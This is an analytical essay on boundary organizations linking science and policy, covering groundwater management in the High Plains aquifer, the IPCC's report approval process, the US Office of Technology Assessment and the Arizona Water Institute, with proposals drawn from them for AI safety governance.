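Cash's most persuasive material concerns computer models of crops, groundwater and farm economics, which county agents and area specialists helped farmers and scientists to produce and use. Farmers reported what happens on their land and said what they needed to find out. Scientists contributed knowledge of how water moves and the skill to build the models. Cash argued that neither group alone could have made a model that people saw as both relevant and scientifically sound. The result worked as a boundary object. A farmer might use it to find out how long a well will last, and a district manager might use it to see what a pumping limit would achieve.

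A simple model from Kansas, more recent than Cash's study, relies on the same division of labour. The state requires everyone with a water right to report how much they pump each year, and nearly all the wells in its groundwater management districts have meters. Each winter, state scientists and officials measure the depth to water in about 1,400 wells. *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas* (Whittemore, Butler and Wilson, 2023) plots each year's change in water level against that year's pumping and fits a straight line. Where the line crosses zero change, pumping equals net inflow, which is the water entering the aquifer minus the water leaving it other than through wells. In southwest Kansas, users pumped an average of 3.9 inches a year, measured as a depth across the whole district, and net inflow was 2.9 inches. Cutting pumping by about a quarter would therefore hold the water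 level steady for now.

The estimate holds for a few decades at most. Some of the inflow is irrigation water seeping back down, and some is still draining from sediments that pumping has recently emptied. Both will shrink once farmers pump less, and farmers may then have to cut pumping again. But the required cut is much smaller than earlier models suggested, and farmers can compare it with the readings on their well meters.

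Building regional models also took cooperation between levels of government. USGS had the computers and modelling expertise, while local water districts knew their own wells and could monitor them. Neither could have produced an assessment that both covered the region and was useful to a particular farmer. In many places, county extension offices brought the two together and helped settle who would study what. Cash therefore extended Guston's concept of a boundary organization, arguing that it can mediate between farm, district, state and federal government as well as between science and politics. Cash had also found that management worked better when decisions at one level left people at other levels room to act.

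### Working with farmers in the tropics

In its early years, the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR), a global network that works in developing countries, used extension mostly to pass knowledge one way, from researchers to farmers. Clark and colleagues explain that the weaknesses of this approach were widely known by the 1990s. It ignored what farmers already knew and started from researchers' solutions instead of farmers' problems. CGIAR's Alternatives to Slash and Burn partnership tried to do research jointly with farmers.

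Clark and colleagues classify the partnership's boundary work by where knowledge came from and what people wanted it for, which gives six kinds.

| | To improve understanding | To support one decision maker | To support a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert source | Deciding whether to accept a new finding | Expert advice, for example to a minister | An assessment for parties in conflict |
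| Several sources | Combining disciplines | Joint research with farmers | Political bargaining |

Farmers and scientists at most sites set priorities and did research together, often because a funder's visit or an evaluation was approaching. The collaboration was rather haphazard, but it generally built trust and almost certainly changed what the scientists studied. Some farmers had joined expecting a major development project, which a research organization could not provide, but they stayed involved. Farmers had few formal ways to hold the scientists to account. Their main protection was the partnership's promise to use participatory methods, which is weaker than a committee with a say over an extension agent's job.

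International environmental campaigners, who had done much to start the programme, blamed deforestation on small farmers' slash-and-burn methods. The partnership did not find support for this view in its early research, so it tried to give national and regional decision makers more influence over the research questions. But many of its local scientists worked for ministries or campaign groups with strong political agendas, so it needed a firmer boundary between the research and their employers' politics. It also recruited "national champions", usually scientists whom both researchers and officials respected, to its steering group. Officials seldom initiated relationships with researchers, so senior scientists had to spend a lot of their own time building them.

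Many farmers with conflicting interests draw on the same aquifer, so deciding how much everyone may take requires negotiation. Advice on when to irrigate helps each farmer make their own decisions, but even excellent advice to all of them could leave this shared problem unaddressed.

### What happened to the water

A quarter of a century after Cash's study, the aquifer is still shrinking in many places. USGS estimates that between about 1950 and 2019 the water level fell by an average of 16.5 feet and the aquifer lost about 10% of its recoverable water. Texas accounts for well over half of that loss. Levels there fell by an average of 44.1 feet, and by 265 feet in one well. High Plains Water District's *2026 Water Level Measurements* (2026) records a further average drop of 0.57 feet in the district's part of Texas, where 51 feet of water-bearing ground remain.

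Nebraska has done much better. Groundwater levels in most of the state have changed by less than 20 feet since irrigation began, although parts of four counties have seen major declines, according to University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Following persistent drought conditions, groundwater-levels continue to decline in Nebraska*. The state's 23 Natural Resources Districts regulate pumping, and some of their rules take effect automatically. Upper Big Blue NRD's *Groundwater Level Decreases Slightly, Remains Above Allocation Trigger* reports that the district's average level fell below a set trigger in 2005, after which users had to report their pumping and certify the land they irrigated. A second trigger would limit how much each user may take. This record fits Cash's admiration for Nebraska, but rain also replaces part of what the state's farmers pump, so water levels alone cannot show how much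 its institutions have helped.

Kansas allows a closer comparison, because one group of farmers accepted binding limits several years before their neighbours did. Earlier programmes in the state tried to save water by making irrigation more efficient. Whittemore and colleagues report that these programmes failed because farmers often used the saved water on other fields or on crops that needed more water. This is roughly what economic theory predicts. Without a limit, a farmer who wants the most profit keeps adding water until the last inch earns only as much as it costs to pump. Better equipment gets more crop out of each inch, which can be a reason to irrigate more. Under a binding limit, an inch used on one field is no longer available for another, so the farmer also has to consider what it would have earned there.

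In 2012 Kansas passed a law that lets local districts propose their own pumping limits, which the state's chief engineer must approve and the state helps to enforce. Irrigators in Sheridan 6, a 99-square-mile area, were the first to use it. From 2013 they allowed themselves 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20% less than before, and each farmer could decide when to use it and on which crops. *Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) found that pumping fell by about 25% compared with earlier years of similar weather. The average yearly drop in the water level shrank from 1.4 feet to 0.6 feet.

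Most of the saving came from more efficient irrigation, which had saved little water before there was a limit. Corn growers in Sheridan 6 harvested about 1% less than neighbours outside it but had 33% more cash left after variable costs, partly because they spent less on energy for pumping. That comparison uses only 31 reports from growers, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Lambert and colleagues compared wells inside and outside the area up to 2023 and found a smaller reduction of 16% in water used per acre. The gap narrowed after 2018, when the neighbours adopted looser limits of their own.

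Sheridan 6 has slowed the aquifer's decline but not stopped it. Whittemore and colleagues estimate that holding the water level steady would take a further cut in pumping of about 19%, and the farmers have renewed their limit twice without tightening it. By 2024, only one of the other areas that tried to copy the plan had a statistically significant fall in water use. The wider district around Sheridan 6 set its limits above what the average irrigator was already using, so only the heaviest users had to change, and by 2022 the district's water use had not measurably dropped.

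The table gives figures for the three western districts of Kansas, from Whittemore and colleagues and from the Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase*.

| District | Aquifer thickness lost since irrigation began | Average yearly fall in level, 1996–2025 | Cut in pumping needed for a steady level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 25% | 0.49 feet | 18% |
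| West-central | 61% | 0.53 feet | 32% |
| Southwest | 45% | 1.66 feet | 25% |

In 2025 the average water level across the Kansas part of the aquifer rose by about 0.2 feet, the first increase since 2019. Rain was a large part of the reason. In *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas*, Buchanan (2026), a former director of the state's geological survey who still helps measure the wells, warns against declaring victory. He describes a well near Goodland where the water was 95 feet down in 1966 and 157 feet down in January 2026. The level fell by more than a foot in the final year, despite the rain.

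The southwestern district, which has the fastest decline, had no binding local plan of this kind in 2023. By early 2026 it was proposing one with reductions of 10%, less than half of what would keep the water level steady. KCUR (2026) reports that the district faced a July deadline, after which the state could order cuts itself, and that more than 200 farmers came to voice concerns. In Sheridan 6, farmers wrote the limits themselves, but the prospect of stricter state rules also helped the plan succeed, according to Orduña Alegría and colleagues.

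### An extension service for AI safety

Frontier labs employ their own safety researchers, but a hospital that adapts a freely available model, or a small company that builds a product on a lab's model, often has none. An AI version of the county agent could help such users test their systems under the conditions in which they run them, and could tell researchers about failures that never appear in a laboratory. Anyone designing such a body could start with the four questions of who pays for it, whom it answers to, what it produces and what happens to those who ignore it.

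Federal, state and local governments share the cost of agricultural extension. Public money would matter for an AI extension service too, because a small company with no public adviser will probably turn to the lab that sells it a model, as farmers who stopped consulting the county agent turned to people who sold pesticides. The service would also need to be based locally to last. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional hubs that help governments use satellite data to manage water. The programme placed them in respected local institutions, whose staff can often find money to continue the work after foreign donors leave.

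The county agent answers to an elected committee and a college. An AI adviser could similarly answer to a board of local users and to a university or a government safety institute. The board should have a say in whether the adviser keeps the job. CGIAR's farmers had little more than researchers' promise to listen.

Extension's shared products are models, field trials and local advice. The AI equivalent might be a set of tests that combines failures reported by users with methods that researchers trust. Kansas can estimate a safe level of pumping because the law makes everyone report their water use in the same form. Without a similar duty to report AI failures, researchers would hear mainly from the most conscientious companies.

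County agents cannot penalize farmers who ignore their advice. Water districts and the state set the limits on pumping. It may be wise to separate advice from enforcement in AI too, because a company will describe its mistakes more freely to an adviser who cannot fine it. But advice alone could backfire, as efficient irrigation did. A better monitoring tool might persuade a company to give an AI agent access to systems it would otherwise have kept closed, leaving the total risk the same or even higher. Somebody would still have to set limits, and a limit that nearly every lab already meets would change little, like the pumping limit in the area around Sheridan 6.

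## Climate assessment: the IPCC, the climate convention's science body and a forecasting institute

Countries share the atmosphere as farmers share an aquifer, because each benefits from its own emissions while everyone bears the warming. Kansas can order its farmers to pump less, but no authority can order national governments to cut emissions. They have to negotiate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, and to do so they need facts that none of them can dismiss as another country's propaganda. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has the job of supplying those facts.

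The IPCC uses volunteer authors to assess published research and does no research of its own. Governments decide what the authors assess and approve the summary of their findings.

### From outline to summary

An assessment has three volumes, each written by a separate working group. They cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). A synthesis report then combines the three. The last two rounds each took about six and a half years.

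Under the IPCC's published rules (IPCC 2018), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to have the report and settle its outline, schedule and budget. Based on her observation of the panel's meetings from 2014 to 2022, De Pryck finds in *Governmental Approval* that the political struggle starts at this stage. For example, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline.

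Governments and observer organizations also nominate authors, but the elected officers of each working group choose among them and can pick people nobody nominated. The officers have to aim for a range of views and regions, and each team should have at least one member from a developing country, normally two or more.

IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and must set out competing views that have serious support. Other experts review it, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft, and each government must submit a single set of comments. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be its authors or reviewers and who help ensure that the authors address the comments. After the panel accepts the report, it posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so a government that tried to slant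 a chapter would leave evidence.

In the last step, governments "accept" the chapters, which means that they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. They discuss and "approve" each line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers are most likely to read. Approval is supposed to mean that the summary is consistent with the chapters, but the rules also let authors change the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, as long as they list the changes.

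### The paragraph on climate justice

Approving a summary usually takes a week, or two weeks online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, the authors sit on a podium, and the chair opens one sentence at a time for discussion. If nobody asks to speak, the sentence stands. If a few delegations object, they and the authors form a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and it may meet for days. If they still disagree, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

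About 450 people attended the Copenhagen session that approved the 2014 synthesis report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). De Pryck retells an account by the philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, of a dispute over a paragraph on climate justice. Delegates came close to deleting the paragraph, probably because any wording on justice bears on who should make the deepest emissions cuts. The authors then threatened to resign, which in Broome's words made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". The next day, shuttle negotiations between the authors and delegates produced a text that both could accept.

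This procedure lets each government make sure that the summary contains nothing that would undercut its position in the climate talks. In return, governments are generally expected not to dispute the approved statements there. The scientists give up the final say over their wording and gain readers who have, in effect, already endorsed the document. They keep a kind of veto, because a summary disowned by its authors would be of little use to anyone, but they cannot threaten to walk out over every sentence.

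They do not always get their way. In the same round of reports, several governments objected to a graph of emissions for groups of countries sorted by income, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both had implications for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them.

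De Pryck's account makes it hard to believe the claim by John Houghton, a former senior figure in the panel, that nobody had ever changed a summary's wording for political reasons. But she also reports that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some give abstract statements a needed reality check. Concessions made before the session are probably more worrying. Authors leave out statements they guess will cross a government's "red line", and these omissions never appear in the minutes.

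### How the convention's science body sorts facts from choices

The climate convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA) decides what to do with the science. Formally, it gives expert advice, and its members are government representatives with relevant expertise. According to Guston and colleagues, Clark Miller argued at the 1999 workshop that the delegates seldom advise anyone and act more like a legislative subcommittee. They ask the IPCC and others for advice, judge how useful it is and pass that judgement to the yearly conference of the convention's member countries.

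Miller called this work hybrid management. A hybrid, in his sense, mixes facts and values so closely that nobody can settle one without the other. His main example is the inventory of greenhouse gases that each country compiles, for which countries must agree on what to measure and how. Methane, for example, traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air much sooner, so a tonne of it counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and roughly 30 over a century. Both figures come from physics, but choosing between them depends on how much one cares about warming in the near future. A country with a lot of cattle has an obvious reason to prefer the century figure, which makes its emissions look smaller.

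When SBSTA's delegates take up a question like this, they bring out assumptions hidden in technical claims. Because the body decides by consensus, any country can hold up a decision, and even a few sceptics get a hearing. The delegates also help experts and officials negotiate a rule that is technically workable and politically tolerable. They refer some choices elsewhere, sending those they declare scientific to an expert body and leaving those they declare political to governments.

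Boundary organizations also have to make their results credible in very different countries. SBSTA has let each country choose methods for counting emissions that its own public will trust, while asking it to compare them openly with the IPCC's default methods. This seems a sensible compromise, since each government can choose its own methods but has to show where they differ from the defaults.

Miller thought this model better than Guston's because it directs attention to the tasks and to which institution performs each one. It describes SBSTA well, but Miller set aside the question of how to tell good hybrid management from bad. This matters because delegates can use the same rules to pick a finding apart whether they want to expose a hidden assumption or waste time. De Pryck cites research on the IPCC's early years that documented many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to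 delay action by focusing on the remaining uncertainties.

### Forecasts for people who could not use them

The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction had the more practical aim of helping farmers, fishers and water managers prepare for the coming season. Its history begins with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. Nobody predicted the El Niño of 1982–83, and farm production in Peru fell badly when the rain failed. In 1986 two climate modellers predicted another for the following year. Rainfall that year was about as low as before, but Peruvian production grew modestly. Two seasons are not much evidence, since much else could have differed between them. Still, researchers concluded that forecasts would help most if they came regularly, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) paid for an institute run by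 the Scripps Institution in California and Columbia University in New York.

Guston presented the institute at the 1999 workshop, and Agrawala, Broad and Guston (2001) later described it in *Integrating Climate Forecasts and Societal Decision Making* as an "emergent" boundary organization facing challenges. By the time of the workshop, the institute had worked on the El Niño of 1997, but its staff were still debating which part of its stated mission to "make and apply climate forecasts" came first. A planning paper from October 1999 included the question of whether the core of the institute should be producing forecasts or applying them.

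Many of the institute's intended users were not equipped to use its forecasts. The institute divided past seasons into the wettest, middle and driest thirds, and published the chance that the next season would fall into each. One staff member said that every farmer wants to know what will happen in his own backyard, but the forecasts covered large areas.

Brazil had users who could act on the figures. Much of its electricity comes from dams, whose managers must choose how high to keep the water. If they keep it high and the rains are heavy, the reservoir floods nearby property and they lose water they could have used. If they keep it low and the rains fail, they have to buy electricity on an expensive spot market to supply their customers.

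A hypothetical example shows how a forecast can save reservoir managers money. Suppose a high reservoir costs them $12 million in a wet season, a low one costs $15 million in a dry season, and neither costs anything otherwise. Without a forecast, they assume wet, normal and dry seasons are equally likely, so the expected cost is $4 million for keeping the water high and $5 million for keeping it low. They keep it high. If a forecast then puts the chance of a wet season at 50% and of a dry one at 20%, the expected cost becomes $6 million for keeping the water high and $3 million for keeping it low, so they should release some.

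To do this calculation, the managers need to know the $12 million and $15 million figures, which requires a model of their own reservoir that converts rainfall into water levels and water levels into money. The Brazilians had such a model. Guston suspected that this local capacity was critical and thought the institute's technical skill "would be wasted" without it. The institute trained people from many countries, but training people does not give them a reservoir model. Its pilot projects advanced where forecasts were accurate, needs were clear and local infrastructure already existed, which suggests that the poorest users were likely to benefit last.

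The institute also looked American, with NOAA as its patron and American universities as its hosts. The original plan included application centres in other parts of the world, but the institute postponed them to build up its core facility in the United States first. Guston counted the users among the institute's principals because they would judge whether the forecasts were relevant, but it is hard to see what they could do about a bad forecast except ignore it. The institute was very young, and its applications division had been running for only a few months, so the case is better evidence of how such a body struggles at the start than of whether it eventually fails.

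### What the climate assessments changed

The IPCC has done much better at producing something its users accept. Negotiators from nearly every country can start from the same approved statements, and they discuss the same temperature limits in the same terms. Its less noticed guidelines for counting emissions may be an even more solid achievement. A promise to cut emissions by 30% means little if each country counts in its own way. The guidelines are a standardized package, because they change what government statisticians do.

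The assessments' effect on emissions policy is much harder to judge. The world emits more today than when the panel published its first report in 1990. Emissions might have been higher still without the panel, but nobody can test that, and the falling price of solar power and domestic politics have also shaped what governments did. Even when governments agree on the facts, each still has an incentive to free ride on other countries' cuts.

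A government can approve a summary without committing itself to the findings. After the panel approved its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not imply American endorsement of everything in the summary. At that year's climate summit a few months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report, for fear that others would use it to call for stricter action. But campaigners have begun to cite the summaries as evidence when they take governments to court, and a government will find it awkward to tell a judge that a summary it approved line by line is wrong.

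### Does the concept fit international bodies?

Scholars of international relations borrowed the idea of boundary organizations to describe bodies like the IPCC, and some of them think this was a mistake. Compagnon and Bernstein (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, object that the idea of an organization standing between science and politics does not match how scientists, officials and other interested groups meet in international institutions. They also think the literature makes weak assumptions about how knowledge and political order shape each other. They consider politicization more likely than the scientification of politics, so they do not see the two as equal dangers on either side of a boundary. In their view, the real task is to produce knowledge that is politically usable.

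One answer is that the people who developed the concept of boundary organizations already knew that science gets politicized. William Clark told the 1999 workshop that his group at Harvard had studied the UN negotiations on the ozone layer and found that everyone assumed a country's science was tainted by its interests. Negotiators also needed evidence that their own citizens would not see as a sell-out. The group became interested in boundary organizations because some institutions had still managed to vouch for the science. On this view, politicization is the reason for having such a body, so finding plenty of it at the IPCC does not count against the theory. Miller's concept of hybrid management also avoids the objection, because it does not assume that science and politics were separate to begin with.

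These are decent answers, but they do not show that the IPCC meets Guston's third criterion, a distinct line of accountability to each side. De Pryck treats the IPCC as accountable to governments, like any other UN organization. Governments agree on the outlines of its reports, control its budget and approve its summaries. No body of scientists has a comparable vote. The authors' power comes from their freedom to withdraw, which saved a paragraph in 2014 but is no use for routine supervision. The critics are therefore right that the IPCC does not answer equally to governments and scientists, although in practice scientists have had more influence than its formal structure suggests.

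### The fight over the seventh assessment's timetable

Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree when to publish the three volumes of the IPCC's seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement provides for a "global stocktake", a review of collective progress meant to guide countries' future targets. The next one ends at a summit in late 2028, so a volume published after that cannot influence it. The delegation of Antigua and Barbuda said in 2025 that the timetable was typically "not negotiated by governments", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, countries failed to settle the timetable for the sixth meeting in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting.

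Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, reduce the reviewing workload and let more countries take part. The delegates in Addis Ababa got as far as four options, which are listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

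| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the first and last options would deliver everything before the summit. Even under those options, the volumes on impacts and mitigation would miss the stocktake's technical phase, when experts review the evidence, because it closes in June 2028. Opponents of a 2028 deadline have a fair point that it would rush the authors, who started only after their selection in August 2025. But with that deadline the whole cycle would still be about as long as the previous two, and a later date also suits any government that would prefer not to face a new volume on mitigation at the summit.

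The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. In early December, countries met online and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to join the meeting. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten of the continent's countries managed to join.

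Governments again put off deciding on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had earlier said that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

### The American withdrawal, and an IPCC for AI

Governments pay for the IPCC through voluntary contributions, and the United States has provided about 30% of them, or roughly $67 million, over the panel's history. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave both the panel and the climate convention. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the IPCC has no formal exit process, so a country leaves by sending no delegates, nominating no authors and paying nothing. The United States had already been withdrawing in this way for most of a year. In March 2025 it missed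 a plenary for the first time since 1988, and it made no contribution that year.

The work has continued without it. Other channels nominated American scientists, and 55 of the new assessment's authors work at US institutions. Universities and foundations are raising money for their travel. Because the authors are unpaid, losing a funder hurts the secretariat and the meetings more than the writing. An international assessment of AI would face the same risk if it relied on voluntary contributions from the country where most of the leading labs are based. Multiyear funding commitments from several governments would partly protect it from the outcome of any one election.

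The IPCC answers to its member governments and, in practice, to authors who can quit. Having withdrawn, the United States will have no say over the wording of the new summaries unless it returns, though a government that intends to disregard the findings may not mind. The designers of an AI panel would have to decide whether to give labs a vote alongside governments, a choice that also matters for the International AI Safety Report. Labs that had approved a summary would find it harder to disown. But a lab with a veto over each line could remove a chart that compared its safety record with its rivals', much as governments fought the graph of emissions by income group.

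The IPCC's rules for counting emissions may be a better model for AI than its approved summary. Labs and governments do not agree on how much risk is acceptable and may not for a long time. They could still agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to record one, just as countries with very different climate policies fill in comparable emissions inventories. Somebody would have to negotiate the definitions, which are hybrids in Miller's sense, and the labs would need a reason to report honestly.

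The IPCC cannot penalize a country that ignores its reports, though the country may face some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit at home. The dispute over the seventh assessment has exposed another weakness in the panel's design, because a government can delay the work while remaining a member. Consensus gave the summaries their authority, but it has also let a minority block the timetable for almost three years. AI labs release several generations of models in that time. An AI panel could keep line-by-line approval for a few central conclusions and still set its publication dates in its founding rules, so that no single member could reopen them.

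## The US Office of Technology Assessment: respected by both parties, then abolished

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised only the US Congress and had to satisfy two parties, while the IPCC has to keep the support of almost 200 governments. The OTA did this well enough for Guston to treat it as a model. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and a year later Congress stopped funding the office.

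Congress had created OTA because it had few technical experts of its own. Most proposals for new technology came from the executive branch, which also supplied the experts who testified for them. In a 1972 debate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". That year's Technology Assessment Act required the new office to give early indications of the good and bad effects a technology might have. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects including energy, health care and national security.

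### From a request to a report

The office's board had six senators and six House members, with each group split evenly between the majority and minority parties. The office's director also sat on the board but had no vote. The board set policy, appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. An advisory council included ten outside experts and the heads of two other agencies that work for Congress, the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The council reviewed the office's work only when the board asked it to.

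A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or most of its members. The board could also order a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but other members of Congress could not.

Staff and outside contractors then defined the question in detail, with help from a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. Federal agencies had to supply any information the office requested, but the law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities. After peer review, the report went to the committee and normally to the public. The process could take 18 months or more.

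The reports laid out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this suited Congress because members often dislike being told what to do and would rather see the pros and cons of each choice. A Democrat and a Republican could cite the same report in support of different bills, so it worked as a boundary object.

The OTA cost little to run. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for its last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors.

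### How two parties pushed the office towards neutrality

The office started badly. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. Erica Goldman tells this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). According to an encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, the second director, Russell Peterson, annoyed the board by trying to set a broad agenda of his own and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, went back to answering committees' requests and kept out of partisan fights. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing panels.

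The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained the office's neutrality in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Organizations that analyse policy often drift towards one party. But OTA had Democrats and Republicans on its board and among its readers, and it took requests from many committees that wanted different things. Neutrality was the safest way to keep their support. Guston built on this explanation. He and his colleagues add that the office negotiated partisan differences anew for each study.

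In 1984, while President Reagan was promoting a shield against ballistic missiles, the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence. The office refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of putting the political goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis, and said the three reviewers Gibbons had chosen to check the paper were unsympathetic to missile defence. But in the same critique, Heritage judged the office's quality controls to be as careful as those of its sister agencies. The Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a 1988 headline, although Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking its missile work that year.

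OTA is a slightly odd example for Guston's theory because both of its principals were political. Scientists served on the advisory council and did plenty of work on the panels, but they could not reject a director or withhold money. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that answering to two rivals encourages balance.

### Why Congress closed it

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, defended the closure on the House floor but still called the office's service "invaluable" and its staff "good, solid professionals". He argued that CRS, the GAO and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work.

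Some Republicans tried to save part of the office. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to CRS, which would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and removed 50 of 190 jobs. The House agreed to a transfer, according to the Senate committee that next handled the bill. But that committee objected that a merger would substantially harm CRS, and the transfer did not become law. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to close down, about two months of its usual spending.

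Budget symbolism best explains the timing. The new majority had pledged to cut congressional staff, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* notes. Guston and colleagues call the closure primarily a sacrifice to fiscal discipline, and Bimber used the phrase "trophy hunting" in the title of a 1998 article on it. Closing the agency saved about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent that year. But a politician can point to an abolished agency more easily than to slightly smaller budgets at several others. Symbolism doesn't explain why Republicans picked this agency, though.

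Slow reports are a weaker explanation for the abolition. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. But senators were already asking about overruns in 1979, and Congress kept the office for another 16 years. The office's staff also gave briefings and testimony, which did not have to wait for a full report.

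Complaints of bias were just as old. Democrats controlled the House until the office's final year, so a suspicious Republican could see almost any earlier House request as a Democratic project. But in the 1995 debate, Packard talked mainly about duplication. The evidence is very thin, but the suspicion of bias probably did more to discourage Republicans from defending the office than to make them attack it.

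The office's small number of users better explains why it was chosen for abolition. Goldman argues that it closed for lack of demand, because too few members ever used it. The rules made this likely, since only a few dozen committee chairs could order a study, and until January 1995 all the chairs in the House were Democrats. Most of the Republicans who voted on the office's future had never been able to order a study. CRS, which answered requests from individual members, survived, but it was also older and larger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

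The office's assessments helped shape laws on energy, the environment and health care. They were salient to the committees that ordered them, but most of Congress did not need them. Goldman, whose organization supports reviving the office, therefore goes too far in saying that it earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

All of this is compatible with Bimber's explanation of how the office avoided becoming partisan, but it shows how little protection a balanced board gives. The parties had equal numbers on the board, but a majority in each chamber could decide the office's budget. In 1995 the House did not appoint its members to the board, so the senators oversaw the office until it closed.

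### The Arizona Water Institute

The Arizona Water Institute, a much younger organization, lost its funding in 2009. Its founders had designed it as a boundary organization to connect the state's three public universities with its departments of water resources, environmental quality and commerce. Arizona is a dry state with fast-growing cities, and the universities had more than 400 staff with expertise in water. Senneville's master's thesis on the institute, *Integrating Knowledge and Action Through Boundary Organizations* (2009), draws on documents, meetings and interviews with about 25 people involved in it. The thesis is fairly critical, even though the institute's director sat on the committee that supervised it.

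Governor Janet Napolitano secured the institute's funding in 2006, with little support from a mostly Republican legislature. The money reached the institute through the universities. Its business plan assumed that it would support itself within five years, largely from intellectual property income. Many of those involved thought this was unrealistic.

Some of its projects were useful. The Navajo Nation's water department asked for help with its network of weather and water gauges. A team from the universities visited the stations, interviewed staff, and worked out how to run fewer stations while filling the most important gaps in the data. Another project began to combine water data from state agencies, universities, tribes and utilities in one public system.

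The director answered to at least six bosses, including a vice president from each university, the head of the state water department and the governor's representative. The institute also had a 36-member advisory board, which most interviewees thought was too large to be much use. Members disagreed about the institute's purpose, with some expecting it to sell Arizona's expertise to the world and others seeing it as a source of small research grants.

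Important university leaders saw the institute as a competitor. The University of Arizona already had a well-funded water programme, and some of its researchers wondered why they needed another. One person told Senneville that a boundary organization needs "real parents", and that the universities had been only foster parents. Then Napolitano left for Washington in January 2009, while the state was cutting its budget. Several people said the institute was just starting to mature, but it had closed by the time Senneville finished the thesis that summer.

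Both cases suggest that a funder can close a body at little political risk if it has no constituency beyond the funder. OTA fits this well. Its admirers outside Congress had no vote on its budget, and too few people in Congress used it regularly to make closing it politically risky. Arizona fits less well because the institute had grateful users outside the government. But the Navajo water department and the river communities it helped had no control over its money, and the universities, which had some, had reasons to let it close. A constituency protects an organization only if its members would lose something from its closure and can influence its budget. Two closures cannot prove this, particularly when one of the organizations was three years old and the state was short of money.

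### Thirty years of attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 budget bill, but the final law left it out. This may be partly because Congress had built a substitute at the GAO. The GAO began with a trial study of biometric technology for border control in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. It then set up a dedicated office, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. In 2018, Congress paid for an outside study of the technical advice it receives. Because of the effort already invested in the GAO, the reviewers did not evaluate reopening OTA.

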